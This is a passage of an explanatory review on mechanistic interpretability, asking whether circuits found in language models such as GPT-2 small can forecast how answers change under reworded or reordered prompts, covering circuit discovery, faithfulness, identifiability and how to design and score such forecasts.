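# Can circuit analysis predict how a language model responds to reworded or reordered prompts?

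## Background: circuits, how they are found, and what prompt sensitivity is

A language model reads a piece of text, the prompt, and scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a model produce those scores, and circuit analysis is one of its main methods. Researchers choose a narrow task, such as working out from a short sentence who received a drink, and search the model for a small set of internal parts, a *circuit*, that performs it. Prompt sensitivity is the tendency, seen in many models, to change answers when someone rewords, reformats or reorders a question without changing what it asks. A circuit that correctly describes how a model reaches its answer should help predict which of those changes will matter. Most of the evidence on whether circuits do this comes from small or mid-sized open models and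 similarly narrow tasks.

### From a prompt to next-word scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This list is the starting value of the residual stream for that position. Each later component reads from these streams and adds its output to them, so at any layer a stream is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier components have added to it.

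Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers update the information a language model stores at each token's position. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. The head's query and key matrices determine where it attends. They compute a query for the current position and a key for each position it can attend to, and a closer match between query and key gives that position a higher weight. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies. An MLP layer transforms the contents of each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP.

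After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary" and the main wrong one is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 sentences of this type and found an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

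### Finding a circuit

Researchers look for a circuit by representing the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can receive its output. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the input to the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

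The search for a circuit starts with pairs of prompts. For subject–verb agreement, a clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the activity on one edge with the activity recorded on the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for "are" drops, that edge carried something the task needed. The choice of corrupted prompt matters a good deal, because anything the two prompts share, including the sentence frame, produces the same activity in both runs, so patching cannot show whether it is important.

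Patching with a corrupted prompt is one form of ablation. Researchers can also set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, since later components may rely on the average value. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar of the sentence but remove the information about which name occurs twice.

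Early circuits took a great deal of handwork. Wang and colleagues began at the logits, found the heads that affected them directly, then found the heads that affected those heads, and so on backwards. Later methods automated the search, first by patching edges one at a time, which becomes expensive as models grow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with an estimate. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimated effect on the loss *L*, a number that rises as the model does worse on the task, is

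(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is the output of *u* on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input to *v* changes. The formula multiplies the change in *u*'s output by this rate. Scoring every edge in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that EAP identified circuits better and much faster than ACDC, the earlier automated method, even though EAP only approximates what ACDC does.

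EAP takes the gradient only at the clean prompt, so an important edge gets a score near zero if the loss happens to be flat there. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients", which averages the gradient over several steps, five in their work, along a straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits failed completely with fewer than 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the indirect object task, however, circuits from both methods levelled off after recovering about 60% of the model's behaviour, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, still call EAP-IG the state of the art and propose a refinement, CEAP, that weights the gradient at each step by how much the activity changed during that step.

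The remaining steps are much the same for all scoring methods. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which researchers score each edge on each prompt, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovers a target share of the model's behaviour, commonly 80%. The prompts in the dataset usually come from a few templates.

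### Faithfulness and edge overlap

The share of behaviour that a circuit recovers is its faithfulness. Let *m* be the average logit difference. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m(circuit) is the score when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and m(empty) is the score after ablating everything. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5, and the circuit 2.9. Faithfulness is then 2.4 divided by 3.0, or 0.8. A circuit that scored 4.1 would have a faithfulness of 1.2. It would do the task better than the model does, which makes it a worse description of the model. Values below 0 are possible too, when the circuit does worse than the empty baseline.

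Some published figures do not use this formula. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 between model and circuit, out of 3.56, and conclude that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) divides the circuit's logit difference, 3.119, by the model's, 3.484, and gets 0.895 for the same task. Neither calculation subtracts the empty baseline, so neither number is strictly comparable with a normalised one.

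*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve is large when circuits perform the task well, while the distance between the curve and 1 is small when circuits match the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance measure for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour. The distance measure is also the relevant one for predicting responses to reworded or reordered prompts, because a circuit that answers correctly on a rewording where the model fails would give a wrong prediction of the model's response.

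Edge overlap compares two circuits by their parts:

overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33, even though each contains half of the other's edges. Overlap is easy to compute but also easy to read too much into. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a country from its capital with one for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). The circuits' components had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. This difference arose partly because the category circuit was much larger and partly because a few edges matter far more than the rest. They found that very low and very high overlap predicted whether circuits would work on each other's tasks, but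 overlap in the middle range predicted little.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". Their prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main parts work as follows on the example above.

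Previous-token heads act at the word "and", just after the first "John", and record there that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Induction heads also act at the second "John", but they use the record left by the previous-token heads to find the "and" and attend to it. Duplicate-token and induction heads both signal that the name has occurred before, and where.

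The remaining steps happen at the final word, "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and pass it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which turns those heads' attention away from "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and Wang and colleagues found that the position information had the greater effect. The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

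Wang and colleagues summarize this as a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. The algorithm fits the model's behaviour on these templates, where GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' own tests revealed more weaknesses in their circuit than the 87% figure suggests. When they knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. They also found negative name movers, which push against the right answer. They then removed further heads from both the circuit and the model to check whether the two still behaved alike. Random removals revealed no problem, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two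 differ by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, 87% of the original effect. They didn't examine the MLP layers, although ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. So the three steps describe what the main heads do on the templates studied, but leave out much of what else the model could do in the same situation.

### Prompt sensitivity and its kinds

A model is sensitive to a prompt change when its answers differ between versions that should get the same answer. The change can be to the *wording*, such as a synonym or paraphrase, or to the *format*, which includes capitals, spacing, line breaks and punctuation. It can also be to the *answer labels*, such as the letters or numbers that name the options in a multiple-choice question, or to the *order* of the options, of worked examples placed before the question, or of the facts in the question.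 *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes separate lines of research on the choice and order of examples, on labels, and on phrasing and structure.

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that formatting choices alone could move accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, a figure later papers still cite. More recent measurements on stronger models are smaller. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways and measured how far accuracy fell under the worst alteration of each kind. The drop, averaged over the four kinds, was 2.58 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.13 for GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, and 11.45 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

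The averages hide large differences between kinds of change:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

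Llama 3.1 8B loses no points when the prompt is paraphrased but more than 21 when stray characters are added at its edges. GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern. A general account of "prompt sensitivity" would therefore explain little, and a mechanistic explanation has to identify which changes affect which models. The paraphrase results may also understate the effect of rewording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

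### How much of it is an artefact of scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without using the model's written reply. Another method searches the reply for an answer in a fixed form. Either method can mark a model wrong for putting a correct answer in unexpected words, and a new template can easily change the model's wording.

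Their test used seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates. It compared these methods with a second language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Human annotators who marked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge.

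This is strong evidence that the older figures were inflated, but weaker evidence that answers are stable. Human annotators marked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and across the six benchmarks only 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved, yet the model still switched between right and wrong on 14% of the sampled questions. Average accuracy can hide these switches because gains and losses cancel. Circuit analysis needs to explain the individual switches, and a fair number of them remain after the change of scoring.

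Later work supports that reading. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, also used a language model as judge, one that accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. They gave eight open models, of 7 to 34 billion parameters, about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of sampled grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording tried. The second figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that got each of 20 rewordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The rewordings may also be faulty, since language models wrote and checked them and no human audited the result. The most damaging type, which breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions, made 48.9% of correct answers wrong. In the printed example, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information,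 which would be the right reply if the rewording had lost some of the numbers. Adding extra whitespace, which cannot remove any numbers, still made 11.7% of correct answers wrong.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the one direct reply to Hua and colleagues, tested whether language-model judges are themselves prompt-sensitive. It gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions, and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself when the instruction stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from one to five, and by 3 to 6 points on three tasks with only two possible verdicts. This sensitivity weakens Hua and colleagues' proposed remedy more than their diagnosis, because they kept the judge's instruction essentially fixed while they varied the template given to the model under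 test.

The objection about scoring also applies to circuit studies. Logit difference compares fixed answer tokens and ignores everything else the model might write. On the IOI sentences, GPT-2 small almost always ranks the correct name above the other name, but it gives the correct name a probability of only 49% on average, and the rest is spread over other words. A rewording can shrink the logit difference while the same name still ranks higher. The model may also write something else entirely after a rewording, even if the logit difference stays the same.

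## The argument that mechanisms predict prompt sensitivity, and what would test it

Apart from random sampling, only two things determine a language model's answer: the prompt and the weights. The argument that circuits should predict prompt sensitivity starts there:

1. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so its next-word scores depend only on the prompt.
2. On a given task, the circuit produces nearly all of the model's preference for its answer, and the rest of the model adds little.
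3. Circuit analysis shows which tokens and positions each part of the circuit reads, and what that part does with them.
4. A change to those tokens or positions should therefore alter the answer in a way that a researcher can work out beforehand.
5. Any other change should leave the answer alone.

If "store" becomes "station" in the IOI prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer should stay "Mary" by step 5, because none of the heads in the circuit responds to the place. If the second "John" becomes "he", a human reader would still say "Mary", but the duplicate-token and induction heads respond to a name that occurs twice, and now no name does. Without their signal, nothing reduces the name-mover heads' attention to "John", so by step 4 the logit difference should fall to near zero. A researcher can derive this prediction without running GPT-2 small. Such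 predictions can be wrong. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still answers correctly when both names occur twice, where the three-step algorithm implies that it should fail.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, distinguish this scientific sense of "prediction" from the usual one in machine learning, where the word means a model's output. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards, though circuit discovery is not one of the four.

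Forecasts are useful because a question has more possible rewordings than anyone can run, and one forecast can cover a whole class of them, such as every wording in which the giver's name occurs only once. For a single prompt, anyone can run the model to see its answer. A forecast also tests an explanation on data that was not used to build it.

### What circuit discovery leaves open

Step 2 is the weak one. Researchers establish a circuit on particular prompts with a particular ablation, and this does not tell them what the omitted components do on other prompts. Let *d*(*x*) be the full model's logit difference on a prompt *x*, and *c*(*x*) the circuit's logit difference when everything outside it is ablated. The remainder is

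r(x) = d(x) − c(x)

A faithfulness near 1 means that *r* is small on average over the discovery prompts, but it does not limit *r* on a new wording *x*′. The model ranks the wrong answer higher whenever *c*(*x*′) + *r*(*x*′) is below zero. Suppose a rewording lowers *c* from 2.9 to 1.0 and *r* from 0.6 to −1.3. The sum is then −0.3, so the model answers incorrectly even though the circuit alone would still answer correctly.

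Patching misses components that respond only to the sentence frame, because the clean and corrupted prompts share that frame. Rewording a prompt changes the frame, which is a reason to expect *r* to change too. Patching is well suited to finding the parts that handle names, but poorly suited to finding parts that depend on punctuation, clause order or the phrasing of an instruction.

Backup components add to the problem. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 very small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, then forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on strings like those in training. The effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial and only weakly correlated with those on familiar strings (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest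 that redundant mechanisms may compensate for a loss on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. If so, an ablation that does no harm on the discovery prompts is poor evidence that the model doesn't need the component on other prompts. These were toy models trained on a single task, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small support the same conclusion.

The circuit also varies with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three standard tasks. When they resampled the prompts from the same dataset, pairs of circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.56, and a circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80 and the disagreement 15%. The paraphrasing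 results look encouraging for rewording, but the two averages cover different tasks because the subject–verb agreement prompts were not paraphrased. Technical settings also affected the circuit. On a year-comparison task, one change of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.086 with the typical one.

These results show that step 2 needs separate evidence for each new kind of prompt, not that circuits are useless for forecasting. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit from one variant of a task often fails on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, argues more generally that an analysis can find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. It describes these limits as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

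### Several circuits can fit the same prompts

Even a circuit that matches the model perfectly on the discovery prompts may have rivals that match it equally well. Imagine a dataset in which every prompt has the form "When [A] and [B] went to the store, [A] gave a drink to". A position circuit copies whichever name comes second in the sentence. A repetition circuit copies the name that occurs only once. On this dataset they always agree, but they disagree once someone reverses the names:

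| Prompt | Position circuit | Repetition circuit |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | Mary |

A model could contain both a position circuit and a repetition circuit. On the original prompt, the position circuit might add 3 to the logit difference and the repetition circuit 2, for a total of 5. After the reversal, the position circuit pushes the other way, so the total is −3 + 2 = −1 and the model outputs "John". A researcher who had found only the repetition circuit, and had checked that it gave the right name on every discovery prompt, would have predicted "Mary". Measuring the logit difference would have suggested that something was missing, since the repetition circuit accounts for only 2 of the 5 points. But if a later component capped the total at 2, either circuit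 alone would produce the full logit difference, and the measurement would no longer reveal the gap. The actual IOI prompts include both orders of names, so they can distinguish these two circuits, but not circuits that differ only in how they respond to something else the prompts have in common.

Lee and colleagues give a similar example. A translation model uses the masculine "el" when it translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, and one neuron controls that choice. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could equally well represent "doctor" or "male". The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor" but not if it represents "male", and only sentences outside the data can show which it is.

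Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when only one fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 candidate explanations in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's internal steps. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect placements in total.

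The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for models that perform many tasks, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further.

The 85 circuits are less of a problem for forecasting than they may seem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and the search used all of them. The circuits therefore agree on all four, and the experiment had no new input on which they could disagree. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but yield identical predictions. Multiple explanations do not hurt forecasting as long as they all predict the same answers to new prompts.

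The parentheses experiment shows that near-perfect accuracy on familiar data may not determine how a model responds to new data. Li and colleagues trained models on strings that two rules classify identically. One rule checks whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal, and the other checks whether they nest properly. The string "))((" separates the rules because its counts match but it does not nest. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, yet on strings like this some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. Unlike in the toy example above, the competing rules are in different models rather than in one.

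The best evidence from a real language model comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit that works with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

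That overlap makes the circuits look more independent than they are. Accuracy fell to 46% when the first circuit was removed from the model, though most of the second should have kept working if the shared edges were unimportant. Chen and colleagues also found a path of three edges that reached 86.7% accuracy alone, and deleting those edges from the full model cut its accuracy from 100% to 31%. When they prohibited these edges, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy that handled both orders of names, but they did find accurate circuits for each order separately. Much as in the toy example, a circuit can fit one order of names without giving us any reason to expect it to work on the other. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, but they object to calling any one of them *the* mechanism.

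There is also evidence that circuits with different edges can be equivalent in practice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the model continues a sequence it has already seen, so "A B C D … A B C" calls for "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using tokens that were rarer or more common in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges that seemed specific to one group also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the tests distinguished the two. Low overlap between circuits' edges is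 therefore not enough reason by itself to expect conflicting forecasts. But they varied the tokens and kept the task's format, so their result is little evidence about rewording.

### Behaviour first, sceptics and defenders

In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) call for a systematic description of what models do before anyone explains how their internal parts do it. They imagine a "Newformer", a new architecture that outperforms transformers and has no attention. Knowledge of attention heads would be useless for studying it, but researchers could still use a list of behaviours to check, such as whether the model repeats phrases or copies its input when asked to paraphrase. They also think good descriptions of behaviour help people find mechanisms. For example, researchers noticed that transformers copy from their input before finding the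 attention heads responsible.

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule *B* that takes an input and gives some feature of the expected output, for example whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. They measure how much such a rule explains by the information it gives about the output:

I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X))

*M* is the model, *X* is a prompt drawn from a chosen distribution, and *R* is the randomness in the model's sampling. *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the output before consulting the rule, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The choice of distribution matters because a rule can provide a lot of information about the model's responses to prompts from one template but none about its responses when the template changes.

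If the model is deterministic, an exact copy of it gets the highest possible score and explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also count the length of the rule, and look for the *B* that minimises

|C(B)| + α H(M(X,R) | B(X))

where |*C*(*B*)| is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and *α* sets how much the remaining uncertainty counts. This puts circuits in direct competition with rules of thumb. If "stray line breaks make this model fail" removes as much uncertainty as a 26-head circuit, it is the better explanation, because it is shorter. A circuit could still earn its extra length by giving correct forecasts for kinds of change that nobody has tried yet, where no rule of thumb exists.

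Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not forecast by tracking molecules. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Any compression would lose the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task, and those parts performed worse after a slight change in the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

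The point about edge cases applies fairly strongly to prompt sensitivity. An answer is most likely to flip when the model scores it only slightly above the alternatives, and then the small contributions that a circuit leaves out can decide the outcome. The point about terabytes is weaker, because forecasting behavior on one narrow task does not require summarizing the whole model. According to the AI Frontiers essay itself, the Chinchilla result suggests that the explanation was partial, so a fuller one might have done better.

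Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and they make falsifiability part of their definition of the field. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe a common assumption that a model will generalise on a task if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm. If so, finding such a mechanism is a good reason to expect the model to cope with harmless rewordings.

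A prompt-sensitive model is difficult to forecast because, by definition, it does not apply a correct algorithm to every wording. Its method works on some wordings, and forecasting its behaviour requires identifying where that method fails and what the model does instead. Kästner and Crook defend the mechanistic approach in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they would probably not be satisfied with isolated circuits. They criticise explanations that break a system into parts without showing how it works as a whole, and argue that safety requires this broader understanding.

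### Forecasting, detecting and running the circuit

Researchers use the word "predict" for three quite different procedures:

| Procedure | What the researcher uses | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The mechanism and the text of the new prompt | People understand the mechanism well enough to extend it to the new prompt |
| Detection | The full model's internal activity on the new prompt | Some internal variable tracks whether the answer is right |
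| Running the circuit | The circuit's own output on the new prompt, with the rest of the model ablated | The circuit's components are enough to reproduce the answer on that prompt |

Detection can be useful, for instance to hold back a doubtful answer. But the researcher reads the internal variable after the model has processed the new wording, when any effect of the rewording may already be visible in the model's activity. A researcher can therefore detect errors well without knowing which rewordings cause them. Huang and colleagues' work is detection in this sense, despite the word "predict" in their title.

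Running the circuit on new wordings is a good way to check step 2 because it directly measures whether the remainder *r* stays small. But a researcher could run a circuit of 1,000 edges without understanding what any of them does. The test also gets easier to pass as the circuit grows, and a "circuit" containing the whole model would match every answer, just like the exact copy that Holtzman and colleagues set aside. Steps 3 and 4 depend on the explanation itself, so only a forecast can test them.

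### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would start with a circuit found on one set of wordings. The researchers would write down what each part of the circuit does, use this to predict whether each new variant of the prompt will change the model's answer and to what, and record the predictions before running the model on those variants. They should also decide in advance how accurate the predictions have to be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies very small transformers, argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, since otherwise a researcher can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

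People who do not know the proposed mechanism should write the new variants and include kinds of change that were absent from the discovery prompts. Someone then has to check that each variant still asks the same question. It would help to pair edits of about equal length, where only one alters a token that the mechanism depends on. If both edits flip the answer equally often, knowing the mechanism predicts no more than knowing that edits of that length are disruptive. The researchers should also repeat the discovery on resampled prompts and derive forecasts from each resulting circuit. Circuits with few edges in common may still give the same forecasts, in which case the identifiability problem does not affect prediction here. If the forecasts differ, the most informative prompts to run are those on which they disagree.

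Scoring needs some care, because most rewordings do not change the answer. Suppose that 150 out of 1,000 rewordings flip it, or 15%. Someone who knows nothing about the model and always says "no change" will be right 85% of the time. Now suppose that a forecast from a circuit names 200 rewordings as flips, and 105 of them are:

| | Answer flips | Answer stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: flip | 105 | 95 | 200 |
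| Forecast: no change | 45 | 755 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The circuit's forecast is right 860 times, or 86%. That is only one percentage point better than always predicting "no change", even though the forecast finds 70% of the flips and the constant prediction finds none. Holtzman and colleagues' measure separates the two much better, because it tracks how much each one reduces the uncertainty about whether a rewording flips the answer. That uncertainty is 0.61 bits. The circuit's forecast removes about 0.16 bits of it, roughly a quarter, while always predicting "no change" removes none.

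A more common measure is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It applies to predictors that give each case a score, with higher scores meaning that a flip is more likely. The curve plots the share of flips above a threshold against the share of non-flips above it, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-flip, with ties counted as half. For example, if two flips have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-flips have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the flip has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average. "No change" also gets 0.5, because it gives every case the same score. The circuit's forecast in the table gets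 0.79.

The rarity of flips does not affect this number, which is its main advantage here but also a limitation. When flips are rare, a predictor with a respectable AUC-ROC can still give many false alarms. In the table, 95 of the 200 warnings are false. Pooling many questions can also inflate the number. Some questions are close calls for the model under any wording, and a predictor that only identifies those questions will rank flips above non-flips without using any information about wording. Comparing rewordings of the same question avoids this problem.

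For the same reason, the forecasts have to be compared with simple predictors that require no circuit. The most obvious is the model's margin on the original prompt, since a small logit difference is easier to overturn. Others are the length and kind of edit, and how often the answer changed on a few rewordings already tried. Two recent works make such a comparison. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores each method by how much it improves predictions of unseen behaviour over methods that only query the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an observer predicts a model's answers to related questions better with an explanation than without one. The model writes these explanations itself, but the same comparison would work for circuits. People would forecast flips using the simple predictors, then again with the circuit added, to show whether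 it improves their forecasts.

The experiment ends with an intervention. Suppose a researcher forecasts that a rewording will flip the model's answer because the S-inhibition heads will no longer receive their signal. The researcher can run the reworded prompt, patch in those heads' activity from the original prompt, and see whether the original answer returns. Patching a similar number of other heads provides a control. If the forecast's explanation is right, the reverse patch, from the reworded prompt into the original, should produce the flip.

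This step is still needed even if the forecasts are accurate. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues found that certain attention patterns on familiar strings were good predictors of whether a model would follow the nesting rule on new ones. But when they disabled attention in models with one type of these heads, the models followed the rule *more* closely, so the heads had predicted rule-following while working against it. Li and colleagues accept this because they value prediction whether or not the predictor is a cause. A user who only wants to know which rewordings are risky could take the same view. The argument in steps 1 to 5 makes a stronger claim, that the answer changes *because* the rewording disturbs the circuit, and this requires both the forecast and the patch to succeed. If the patch restores the answer but the forecasts were no better than the simple predictors,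 the researcher can explain a flip after it happens but could not have anticipated it.

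## Forecasts worked out from a mechanism and tested on longer or reordered prompts

Several research groups have carried out parts of such an experiment by working out what a mechanism implies for a new kind of prompt, then running the model on prompts of that kind. In the clearest case, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) explained in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* how a small model closes the brackets of a Python list. Their explanation implied two ways to make the model close a list wrongly, and both worked.

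### A model trained to have readable circuits

Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero and every neuron has a great many connections. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron has few connections and a person can follow them. Most of the models had eight layers and could process at most 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained them only on Python code, which they generated with versions of GPT-4.

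Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else frozen at its average over the training data. These circuits are made of single neurons and single channels, which are much smaller than the attention heads of the IOI circuit. A channel is one number in the list that a component reads or writes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The group then picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one by hand.

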